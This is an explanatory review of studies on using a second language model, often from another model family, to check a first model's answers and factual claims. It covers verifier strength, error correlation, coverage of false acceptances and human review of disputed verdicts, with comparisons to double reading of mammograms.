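*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares checkers while keeping the task and instructions the same. Three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each made four attempts at every mathematics problem. When a model's four answers differed, a checker read one solution for each distinct answer and either chose one or kept the majority answer. The checker was either the small model itself or gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters.

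| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| The small model checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, same instructions | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free to reason as it likes | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |

The small models' results got worse when they checked their own answers, but improved on all three tests when the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked them. The hardest test, JEEBench, comes from India's engineering entrance exams. Half of each test consisted of altered problems that gpt-oss-120b had helped to select, but results also improved on the unaltered half.

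Agrawal and colleagues also worked out how good a checker must be before its verdict should overrule a vote. On their trial problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. The odds are 3.5 to 1 for the first and 0.11 to 1 for the second, so the majority answer starts about 32 times ahead. The strength of an acceptance is the ratio

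Λ = (share of right solutions accepted) / (share of wrong solutions accepted)

A checker can overrule a three-to-one vote only if its Λ is greater than about 32. On GSM8K, the small models had a Λ of 1.6 when they checked themselves, and gpt-oss-120b had a Λ of 47.5. A user with some labelled claims can calculate Λ for any checker before paying for it.

This is good evidence that the choice of checker matters. But gpt-oss-120b differed from the small models in family, size and training for reasoning, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference matters. They also didn't test whether gpt-oss-120b would have done better by solving the original problems itself.

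### Better sources

For factual claims, the evidence a checker is given may matter more than the choice of checker. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without sources, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement with PolitiFact. Versions trained to reason weren't consistently better. Where they improved, the gain averaged 0.06, and one Gemini version scored 0.03 lower. Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised scores by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

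That figure exaggerates the benefit of good evidence, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the software nearly always retrieved the right article. A model could therefore score well by copying the verdict. The result shows the value of finding an existing fact-check, but it is weak evidence of how well models judge a claim from ordinary sources.

Built-in web search is a slightly fairer test. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, although the model linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page, so paying for search doesn't guarantee better evidence.

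### Where a fact-checking system goes wrong

A wrong verdict can come from missing evidence or from a misreading of it, and each calls for a different purchase. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these causes by saving what the system had at each step:

- Retrieval finds passages for a search query.
- Search control decides what to search for and whether to search again.
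- Selection picks at most eight passages for the judge.
- Judgement is the model's verdict on the claim, based on those passages.
- Validation applies fixed rules that can change a verdict to "not enough information".

A system built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model checked 293 claims. It first searched small collections of the evidence that human annotators had used, and then the full sources, which included nearly 21 million Wikipedia passages. The table covers the claims for which annotators had recorded evidence.

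| Cause of the error | Small collections | Full sources |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence present but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence lost in selection | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Evidence complete, verdict wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, nearly all the errors came after the system had found the evidence, so a better judge could have helped but more searching could not. With the full sources, most errors involved missing evidence, which a second judge reading the same passages would also have lacked. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because for one of the three sets of claims the researchers could check only whether the system had reached the cited web page, and other pages might also have contained enough to settle a claim.

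An agent that planned its own searches was not clearly more accurate than a single search, though it used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 further claims, it scored 1.5 points lower, with an interval for the difference from −5.2 to +2.1.

### Ten judges with the same passages

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical passages to ten judges from eight model families. Annotators had decided that the evidence either supported or refuted 215 of the claims. On these claims, the judges' final verdict was "not enough information" in 8% to 38% of cases, depending on the judge. Larger models didn't abstain less. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest rate, below two larger Qwen models.

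Many of these abstentions fell on the same claims. At least seven of the ten judges abstained on 26 of the 215 claims, and none abstained on 76. On those 26, a second family would usually have abstained too. The researchers didn't check whether the passages in this part of the study were sufficient, so some abstentions may have been correct. The judges may also have needed more explicit proof than the annotators did. In the main experiment, for instance, a passage described a film as science fiction, but the Qwen judge did not conclude that the film wasn't horror.

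When both models answer "not enough information", the user can at least see that the claim is unresolved, unlike when both accept a false claim. But a user with only one model can also send every such verdict to a person.

### Fixed checks before a model's judgement

Some questions about a claim have exact answers, and ordinary software can find them more consistently than a model and with less computation. If a claim cites a source, a program can check whether the source exists, whether its title and date match the citation, whether the publisher has retracted it, and whether a quoted sentence appears in it. The model then has the narrower task of judging whether the passage supports the claim.

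Suppose the teacher's handout cites an encyclopaedia for the claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1867, and quotes a sentence from the entry. If the sentence isn't in the entry, the program reports a false quotation without using a model. If the entry gives 1869, the model only has to compare two years and doesn't need to recall when the canal opened. If the program can't open the source, it should mark the claim as unresolved rather than let it pass.

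These checks establish that a citation is genuine, but not that the claim is true, because a real page can be wrong, out of date or about something else. The checks also can't help with a claim that has no source until someone finds one.

Software can also compare a model's verdict with its own reasoning. In one case from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that refuted this and correctly explained that it did, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. In 27 cases across the ten judges, a firm verdict contradicted every passage assessment the judge had been confident about. In 19 of them, the assessments pointed to the right label. A program could have flagged all 27 for a person to review without the expense of another model.

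Badly designed rules introduce errors, though. One of the system's rules looked for reporting verbs such as "said" or "declared". When it found one, another model call checked whether the sources established who had said what. With the small collections, this check overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. The software also ran the check on a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because it mistook "states" for a verb.

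### Calling a second model only when the first is unsure

A user who does want a second model can save money by running it on only some questions. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, designed a procedure for this:

1. Draw ten answers from the first model and measure how much they differ in meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 1.
2. If the answers differ very little, accept the first model's answer. If they differ a great deal, treat it as false.
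3. If they fall in between, draw ten answers from a second model and decide by how far the two sets differ.

In a test of 20 pairings of five open models on three sets of factual questions, adding a second model improved the detection of false answers, sometimes even when the second model was weaker than the first. With the strongest second model, a procedure that skipped 13.5% to 28% of the calls to it kept 95% of this improvement.

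The weakness is in step 2. Suppose the first model gives six answers of "1867" and four of "1869" for the opening of the Suez Canal. If a pair of answers scores 1 when the years match and 0 when they don't, the average score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the measured difference is 0.48 and the second model will probably run. But if the first model answers "1867" all ten times, the difference is 0, and the procedure accepts the wrong year without running the second model, which might have answered "1869".

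Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a very consistent answer is likely, but not certain, to be true. Their scores average over all questions, so they can stay high even if the procedure misses a small group of confident errors. But those are the errors people most want a second model family to catch, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement was most informative when the first model seemed surest.

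Agrawal and colleagues' procedure has a similar gap, because it called the checker only when a small model's four answers differed. On JEEBench, 46% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Skipping the checker on those questions didn't affect their results, since it could only choose among answers the small model had already given. But a person who used the same rule to decide what to review would miss all of those errors.

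### What a single checker cannot do

Defenders of using a second model family reply that nobody knows in advance which single checker is best. In the test by Pavlíček and colleagues, a different judge led on each of the three sets of claims. gpt-oss-20b led on one with 85% accuracy but scored 60% on another, 12 points below the leader. In Song's experiment, Claude in a new session did best on code, but every outside reviewer beat every Claude reviewer on tutorials. Kohli found that a panel was hardly better than its best judge, but identifying that judge in advance requires labelled claims.

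This objection is strongest for a user who checks many kinds of claims and has no labelled examples. Someone who checks thousands of similar claims can label a few hundred and use them to choose the best checker.

The other objection is that rerunning a model can't reliably expose the mistakes it makes consistently. Agrawal and colleagues studied how a small model checked solutions to problems that each had one altered condition. In 83% of 41 such checks, the model discussed the altered condition and still approved a solution that misused it. In one problem, the pay was $4 for each mowing after the first four. The model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing.

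*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports this objection with a wider comparison. Models were biased toward accepting wrong solutions when they checked their own work or that of a model from the same family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a checker in another family. Among checkers from other families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. The benefit therefore seems to come from dissimilarity, which is more likely between models from different developers but not guaranteed.

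Better sources can correct a wrong date that every model family has learned, but a checker can still misread them, and a second family may catch the misreading. Replacing a checker with a stronger one can also mean missing errors that the old one would have caught. In Song's comparison of pairs, Claude found 21 planted errors that GPT-5.4 had missed, although a second GPT-5.4 review would probably have found some of them too.

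## How many errors disagreement exposes

A disagreement trigger's coverage is the share of the better checker's false acceptances that the second checker rejects. People who favour a second family expect this share to be high, while those who think the families make too many of the same mistakes expect it to be low. Coverage depends only on each checker's rate of false acceptance and the correlation between their errors.

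In the most direct measurements, which used open models, disagreement exposed about two fifths of errors on average. These measurements also suggest that choosing the second checker from a different family hardly changes how many false claims get past both. Family could matter more for checkers that rarely err, but nobody has tested this properly.

### From error rates to false agreement

The calculation uses only false claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that the two checkers accept. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the rate of false agreement. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

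Cov(E₁, E₂) = false agreement − p₁p₂

The error correlation r is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the checkers tend to err on the same claims. Coverage is then

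coverage = 1 − false agreement / (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)

In the earlier example, one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims, which is the chance term in the formula. The square root is 0.065, so a correlation of 0.26 adds 1.7 percentage points, and both checkers accept 2.2% of false claims. The table applies the formula to 1,000 false claims, of which the better checker accepts 50.

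| Error correlation | Both accept | Better checker's mistakes exposed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 28 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 21 | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these rates) | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family.

The second checker is useful even at a correlation of 0.36. The better checker alone would let 50 false claims through. If a reviewer read every disagreement and always judged correctly, 29 would get through, or 22 if the correlation were 0.26. But a single checker that accepted only 2.2% of false claims would also let 22 through, without a reviewer.

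Coverage depends on how often the second checker accepts false claims, as well as on the correlation. If the better checker accepts 5% of false claims and the correlation is 0.26, a second checker that also accepts 5% gives a coverage of 70%. One that accepts 20% gives only 35%, because it accepts more of the false claims that the better checker missed. A weak model is therefore a poor choice of second checker, even if its errors are fairly independent.

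If both checkers have the same error rate p, the formula becomes much simpler:

coverage = (1 − p)(1 − r)

The correlation in the formula must be between the checkers' errors on false claims only. Kohli and Chen calculated theirs from errors on all items, so we can't use their values directly. A strict checker errs mostly on true claims and a permissive one mostly on false claims. Their errors can therefore look almost uncorrelated across all claims, even if the permissive checker accepts every false claim that the strict one accepts.

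### Fifteen open models judging fixed claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement for pairs drawn from 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models came from five families: Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J. The claims came from five datasets:

- Geometry of Truth has short statements of fact, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two."
- TruthfulQA pairs questions with true and false answers, many of the false ones popular misconceptions.
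- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- RTE asks whether one text follows from another.
- IMDB pairs film reviews with a claim about whether the review is positive or negative.

The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. For the text output, they asked whether the claim was true and recorded the probability the model gave to "Yes" as its next word. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false training claims, while a logistic probe fits the dividing line between the two groups directly.

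Probes can detect information that a model's one-word answer doesn't express, but they need labelled claims for training and access to the model's internals. Someone who uses GPT or Claude through an ordinary subscription has neither.

The family comparison used the probes:

| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
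| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation. False agreement fell by less than a point with the mass-mean probe and rose by half a point with the logistic probe. The researchers' analysis rules out an average reduction of more than 1.8 points with either probe.

This comparison is slightly biased against mixed pairs, because GPT-J and OLMo were less accurate than average and, with only one model each, appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the mass-mean probe and stayed at 8.4% with the logistic one. When the researchers also required the two models to be similar in size, they found no clear effect of family on either the correlation or false agreement. That comparison had only 72 combinations of model pair and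 dataset, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

The formula shows why a lower correlation helped so little. In the fairer comparison, the mass-mean probes had an error rate of about 21%. At that rate, about half of the false agreement is chance overlap, which a different family reduces only if it is also more accurate. The other half comes from the correlation, and it fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims.

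False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Picking the pair with the least correlated errors often meant picking weak models. On Geometry of Truth, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, while the best pair had 0.6%. On BoolQ, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%.

The best mixed pair did at least as well as the best same-family pair on four of the five datasets. But there were more mixed pairs to choose from, and shuffling the family labels at random reproduced most of this advantage.

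The probes in a pair were trained on the same labelled claims, which could have given them some of the same errors. Training them on separate halves of the claims didn't change the result much. The correlation fell by 0.04 for the logistic probes and not at all for the mass-mean probes, and false agreement stayed the same.

The other objection concerns wrong labels. The Geometry of Truth statements are so simple that their labels are nearly always right, yet the average correlation on them was 0.36.

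### Coverage from probes and from written answers

On average, disagreement exposed 43% of the better probe's false acceptances with mass-mean probes and 39% with logistic probes. A reviewer who checked only the claims on which the probes disagreed would therefore miss about three in five of the better probe's false acceptances.

This figure is lower than the 57% given by the simple formula for equal checkers, using an error rate of 21% and the mass-mean probes' overall correlation of 0.28. The difference is probably due largely to pairs of unequal accuracy, since a weak partner exposes fewer of a good checker's mistakes.

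Coverage was far lower for text outputs. The table shows the median across pairs on three of the datasets. Its probe figures don't match the averages above because they come from a separate part of the study that trained the probes differently.

| Dataset | Text outputs | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | 3% | 63% | 88% |
| RTE | 16% | 48% | 51% |
| IMDB | 1% | 47% | 54% |

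At 1% coverage, disagreement would expose only one in a hundred of the better checker's mistakes, too few to be useful as a trigger for review. The main cause of low coverage was the checkers' strong tendency to answer "Yes". If one checker accepts 70% of false claims and another accepts 60%, both must accept at least 30% of them, however different their knowledge is. At least half of the better checker's errors on false claims are then shared, which limits coverage of those errors to 50%. In the main comparison, pairs of text outputs jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims.

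To remove this bias, the researchers raised each output's cut-off until the model accepted as many claims as its mass-mean probe did. False agreement then fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. So more than half of the outputs' false agreement came from accepting claims too readily, which a user can correct without changing models.

The probes' remaining advantage came from accuracy. The chance term was 9.3% for the adjusted outputs and 5.4% for the probes, while the correlation term was nearly the same, at 4.0% and 3.7%. These results suggest that it is better to choose a more accurate checker than a more different one.

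The figures for text outputs are a poor estimate of what a careful user would get today. The models had to answer in one word, without the usual chat format, and some were base models not trained to follow instructions. A current assistant that reasons about a claim before judging it probably has a much weaker bias towards "Yes". The result is still a good reason to test both checkers on some claims known to be false before relying on their disagreements.

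### When both checkers rarely err

The probes made many errors. With more accurate checkers, correlation accounts for a larger share of the overlap. Chance overlap shrinks with the square of the error rate, so it almost disappears when both checkers are good, while the correlation term shrinks only about in proportion to the error rate. This table assumes two equally accurate checkers and compares the same two correlations as before.

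| Each checker's error rate | False agreement at r = 0.36 | False agreement at r = 0.26 | Relative reduction | Share due to correlation at r = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 16% | 51% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 21% | 70% |
| 2% | 0.75% | 0.55% | 26% | 93% |

Using a different family could therefore matter more for accurate checkers, but lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by at most 28%, however rare errors become. Coverage rises from 51% to 59% at the 20% error rate and from 63% to 73% at the 2% rate, so the gain is only slightly larger for the better checkers. Cutting both error rates from 2% to 1%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce false agreement by about half, so a more accurate pair is still the better choice if one is available.

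This reasoning assumes that the correlations stay the same as checkers improve, which would have to be measured. In Kohli's four tests, the panel's accuracy was 72%, 78%, 89% and 93%, and the average error correlation was 0.39, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.44, respectively. Each test used a different task, so the results don't show what happens when checkers improve on one task. But they give no reason to expect shared errors to disappear as accuracy rises.

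Better models may share more of their errors. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the average correlation among the seven remaining judges was 0.44, up from 0.39 for the full panel. Kohli attributes this to the best judges concentrating their errors on the same hard items.

For choosing model families, the difference in correlation between same-family and mixed pairs matters more than the overall level of correlation. Limited evidence suggests that this difference is larger where models are more accurate. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.05 higher for same-family pairs than for mixed pairs on the hardest test, and 0.11 higher on the easiest. Chen found a difference of 0.07 on a mix of tests where the best model scored 92%, and 0.02 on MMLU-Pro, where the best scored 85%. Kohli had only two same-family pairs, and Chen's easier test also covered more subjects,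 so the pattern could have other causes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for products in online shops, found a larger difference. Across 210 pairs of judges, the error correlation averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. If those correlations held for false acceptances, two checkers with a 10% error rate would have a coverage of 42% if they came from the same family and 59% if they came from different ones. That would be a good reason to pay for a second family. However, the 21 judges seem to include the same models with different prompts. The within-family correlation may therefore be high partly because a model makes similar mistakes whatever the prompt, and two different models from one developer might share fewer mistakes.

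### Stronger models checking each other's answers

Gorbett and colleagues studied fixed claims and one-word verdicts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* studied the other common arrangement, in which one model solves a problem and another reasons step by step about whether the solution is right. The problems included Sudoku, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

In this arrangement, the first model's mistakes go unnoticed when the checker accepts its wrong solutions. The study compared the share of wrong solutions accepted by 21 models trained to follow instructions or to reason. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families.

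This is the best evidence that checking with a different model family becomes more useful as models improve. One possible reason is that strong reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses an error during its own checking, it will probably miss it again. The researchers propose a similar explanation for why strong models gain little from checking their own solutions, but they did not test it directly.

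The study counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although Alibaba developed both, so some of its mixed pairs came from the same developer. It also covered open models with at most 72 billion parameters. A checker's false acceptance rate depends on both how permissive it is and which model's answers it checks, so the trend doesn't measure error correlation alone.

### Why the perplexity results looked better

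Gorbett and Jana's results for cross-model perplexity, which measures how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model, seem more favourable to using a second family. But the two studies mostly address different questions. Gorbett and Jana compared using a second model with using the first model's own uncertainty, whereas Gorbett and colleagues compared a second model from another family with one from the same family. A second model can therefore be useful even if its family makes little difference.

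Gorbett and Jana also counted a different model's errors than coverage does. They measured how well the second model exposed the first model's errors, and the second was at least as accurate in all their pairings. Coverage counts the better checker's errors, which are harder to expose. With error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.26, disagreement exposes 78% of the weaker checker's false acceptances but only 56% of the better one's. Someone who already uses the best available model and adds a slightly weaker one should expect a figure closer to 56%.

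Finally, perplexity is a graded score, so it can distinguish answers that would get the same true-or-false verdict. If the second model gives wrong answers a probability of 0.6 and right answers 0.95, a verdict would accept both, but the wrong answers would still have higher perplexity. This is of doubtful help with errors that both models make. In one MMLU pairing, average perplexity when only the first model was wrong was about nine times the average across the other three outcomes, which included both models being wrong.

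The two studies agree on direct verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues got the lowest coverage from text outputs, which they obtained in almost the same way as the yes-or-no verdicts that Gorbett and Jana found close to useless.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies measured coverage for the checkers people would choose today. Gorbett and colleagues used open models and switched off reasoning in the six that supported it. Some datasets included a passage to judge from, but no model could search for evidence.

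It isn't obvious how these limits affect the comparison between families. Reasoning and searching for evidence should reduce errors on many claims, but they could make the remaining errors more correlated, as reasoning did for Kohli's judges.

A direct test would pair one current model with three partners in turn: the same model in a new session, a different model from the same developer, and a model from another developer. The two different models would need the same measured error rate as the first. All the checkers would reason before answering and use the same instructions and sources, and the researchers would align their cut-offs so that differences in strictness didn't affect the result. People would determine which claims are false without relying on any of the models. A second round could let each checker find its own sources.

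Such a test needs many false claims, because accurate checkers make few mistakes. If each checker accepts 5% of false claims, correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 would give coverage of 61% and 70%. The researchers would need about 400 of the first checker's mistakes, and therefore about 8,000 false claims, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also have to repeat the test with models from several developers, because pairs vary so much that one GPT model and one Claude model can't represent their families.

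## What people find when they read the disputed claims

The share of disputed claims that turn out to be false varies widely. In two British breast screening services, 2% to 5% of the mammograms on which two readers disagreed led to a cancer diagnosis. In a study of news summaries, people found unsupported content in about 90% of the summaries on which two AI models disagreed. The share depends on how common errors are in the material and how often the checkers raise false alarms.

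The arithmetic and the screening data both suggest that claims both checkers reject contain errors more often than disputed ones. People also find disputed claims hard to judge, so a reviewer can't easily tell which checker is right.

### What a flag can mean

Suppose two checkers disagree about a handout's claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. The claim is true, so one checker is wrong and the handout needs no correction. If the handout instead says 1867, both it and one of the checkers are wrong. If they disagree about whether the canal "halved" the voyage to Bombay, perhaps neither checker is wrong, because the claim is too loose to have a single right verdict.

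### Ten thousand claims

An invented example shows how many disputes of each kind to expect. Two checkers judge 10,000 claims, of which 500 (5%) are false. Each checker accepts 20% of the false claims and rejects 5% of the true ones. The correlation between the checkers' errors is 0.3 within each group.

The formula for false agreement gives 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.8% as the share of false claims that both checkers accept, or 44 claims. Each checker accepts another 11.2% that the other rejects, so they disagree on 22.4%, or 112 claims. The same calculation for the true claims gives 159 that both reject and 632 on which they disagree.

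| Verdicts | Claims | False claims among them | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 8,753 | 44 | 0.5% |
| They disagree | 744 | 112 | 15% |
| Both reject | 503 | 344 | 68% |

A disputed claim is three times as likely to be false as a claim picked at random, and 30 times as likely as one that both checkers accept. Still, 85% of disputed claims are true. True claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1 here, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of them produces many disputes.

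A reviewer who reads the 503 claims that both models rejected will find 344 false ones, three times as many as in the 744 disputed claims. If only disagreement triggers human review, nobody will read these 503 claims. If the software deletes them all without review, it will also delete 159 true claims.

If the checkers' errors were independent, they would disagree on about 1,060 claims, of which 160 would be false, and only 20 false claims would get through. The correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of disagreements by about 30% and more than doubles the number of false claims that get through. A fall in disagreements after replacing one checker therefore doesn't show that the checkers have improved, because in this example each makes the same number of mistakes with or without the correlation.

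The yield gives no warning either, because it is 15% in both cases. If each checker errs on a share e of a group of claims, and the correlation is r, then

share disputed = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

The correlation reduces disputes over true claims and over false claims by the same factor, so the yield doesn't change. It would change if the correlation differed between true and false claims.

The share of false claims in the material matters much more. With the same checkers, the yield would be 46% if a fifth of the claims were false and 3% if one in a hundred were. A low yield may therefore mean only that the text contained few false claims.

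### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening is a well-measured precedent. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 examinations in Norway's national programme:

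| Readings before the recall | Recalls | Cancers found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one reader was suspicious | 8,810 | 697 | 7.9% |
| Both readers were suspicious | 10,970 | 2,327 | 21.2% |

As in the invented example, jointly flagged cases turned out to be cancer much more often than disputed ones. But a programme that ignored the disputed cases would have missed 23% of the cancers that screening found.

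The study also counted 911 cancers that came to light between screening rounds. In 735 of them, both radiologists had read the mammogram as normal. Some of these tumours may not have been visible yet, so the 735 are not necessarily all shared mistakes. In another 117, the consensus meeting had dismissed a suspicious finding on the mammogram, so reviewing a dispute doesn't guarantee the right answer, even when specialists do it.

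The Norwegian yield for disputes excludes those that the consensus meeting dismissed, whereas two British audits included all disputes. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reported 5,635 disputes, 1,519 recalls and 128 cancers in the Coventry area, a yield of 2.3%. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reported 815 disputes, 312 recalls and 40 cancers at a unit in Northern Ireland, a yield of 4.9%. Both yields are low, but they are higher than the cancer detection rate for all screening examinations in Norway, which was 0.62%.

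*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports results from screening without arbitration. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 of 99,013 women, and 616 of them (21%) had cancer. The second radiologist recalled another 612, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer and 530 were false alarms.

Hospitals accept several false alarms for each cancer they find because a missed cancer does so much harm. A wrong date in a handout is much less serious, so checking several correct claims to find one error may not be worth a teacher's time.

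### How people ruled on disputes between models

The study of news summaries had a far higher yield. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each summary for content that the original article didn't support. The summaries came from two existing tests with human labels. Two of the researchers then re-judged 141 summaries on which the human label and the two models did not all agree.

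By our count from the published breakdown, the two models disagreed on 57 summaries. The final ruling was that 51 of these (89%) contained unsupported content. On SummEval, the larger test, 31 of the 37 disputed summaries did, compared with only about a fifth of all its summaries.

The yield is probably high partly because a summary of 50 or 60 words makes several claims, and one unsupported detail is enough to fail it. The models also had to quote the words they flagged, which gave the adjudicators something specific to check. But the true yield is probably lower than 89%, because the models may have influenced the rulings. The adjudicators saw the models' reasons before they ruled, and if the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a vote that included both models' verdicts settled the case.

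In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities and costs less than 1% as much. The person who ruled on the disputed cases did not see the models' verdicts. On two of the three tests, the models chose the better of two answers. On the third, HaluEval, they decided whether given evidence supported an answer.

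| Test | Disputes | Person sided with GPT-6 | Person sided with JEV | No clear ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, hard questions | 69 | 57 | 1 | 11 |
| RewardBench, ordinary questions | 29 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| HaluEval | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Across all three tests, the person overruled GPT-6 on only 8 of 108 disputes. Someone who could afford GPT-6 would have lost little by always accepting its verdict. When one checker is clearly better than the other, human review of their disputes mostly confirms the better checker's verdicts.

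The main weakness of this evidence is that only one person, a member of the research team, judged every item. The plan called for a second person to judge them too, but Claude Fable 5.1 did the second pass instead, and an author decided the 39 items on which the two passes differed. The passes agreed on only 58% of the RewardBench items, so the figures for that test are much less reliable than those for JudgeBench.

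When models are more evenly matched, it is harder to settle their disputes by always trusting the same one. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, took 624 claims with cited web pages from a long report that contained many deliberate errors. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether each page was relevant to its claim and whether the page supported the claim. They were unanimous on 870 of the 1,248 questions, and a person ruled on the other 378.

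None of the six models reliably matched the person's rulings. Individual models agreed with the person on 38% to 85% of the 263 disputes about relevance, and on 43% to 67% of the 115 about support. If the person's rulings are correct, even the best model on support got about a third of those disputes wrong.

Those figures come from a panel of six checkers, in which one dissenter creates a dispute, and 44% of the disputes had only one dissenter. Two checkers would produce fewer disputes. Leung and colleagues later ran eight models on the same questions and found that pairs disagreed on 6% to 23% of them. The pair that disagreed most also differed most in strictness, with one model passing 49% of the items and the other 28%.

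### When the label is wrong

Researchers usually measure yield by comparing the verdicts with an answer key. If the key wrongly marks a claim as true, a checker that correctly rejects it appears to have raised a false alarm.

In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, human adjudicators re-read cases where both models contradicted the original label. They agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one test and 55 of 63 on the other. The adjudicators had read the models' reasons, so persuasion could partly explain this agreement.

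Because the rulings by Li and colleagues were blinded, persuasion is unlikely to explain the whole effect. JEV and GPT-6 both contradicted the label on 26 HaluEval items, and the person judged the label wrong on 24 of them. In most of these, the test had marked an answer as unsupported although the evidence supported it. On JudgeBench, however, the person sided with the models in only 1 of 15 such cases, upheld the label in 4 and found no clear answer in 10, so how far to trust the labels depends on the test.

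Tests with planted errors have a similar problem, because the text may contain other errors too. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people read 25 of the answers that an AI judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted false claim. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. Two of the other flags came from labelling mistakes and one was unclear, so none was definitely a false alarm. An experiment that counts only planted errors can make a checker look much less useful than it is.

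### Disputes with no clear answer

Some disputes come from the wording of the question rather than from the claim. In the study by Leung and colleagues, the instructions for judging relevance asked, among other things, whether the page provided supporting information for the claim, which overlapped with the separate question about support. When a page was on topic but contradicted the claim, some models answered "relevant" and others "not relevant". This was the most common source of the 263 disputes about relevance, and rewriting one instruction might have prevented many of them.

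Other disputes involve cases that people also disagree about. In *ReviewMap*, Na and Kim (2026) asked three open models to sort 470 peer-review comments by whether each one assessed a paper's claims or judged its value. Five people sorted the same comments, and the researchers treated the most common human answer as correct.

The models split on 69 comments, or 15% of the total. The models' majority differed from the people's on 47 comments, and 30 of those were among the 69. Disagreement therefore worked well as a trigger for review, because a reviewer who read only the 69 comments could have caught almost two-thirds of the apparent errors and found one in 43% of the comments they read.

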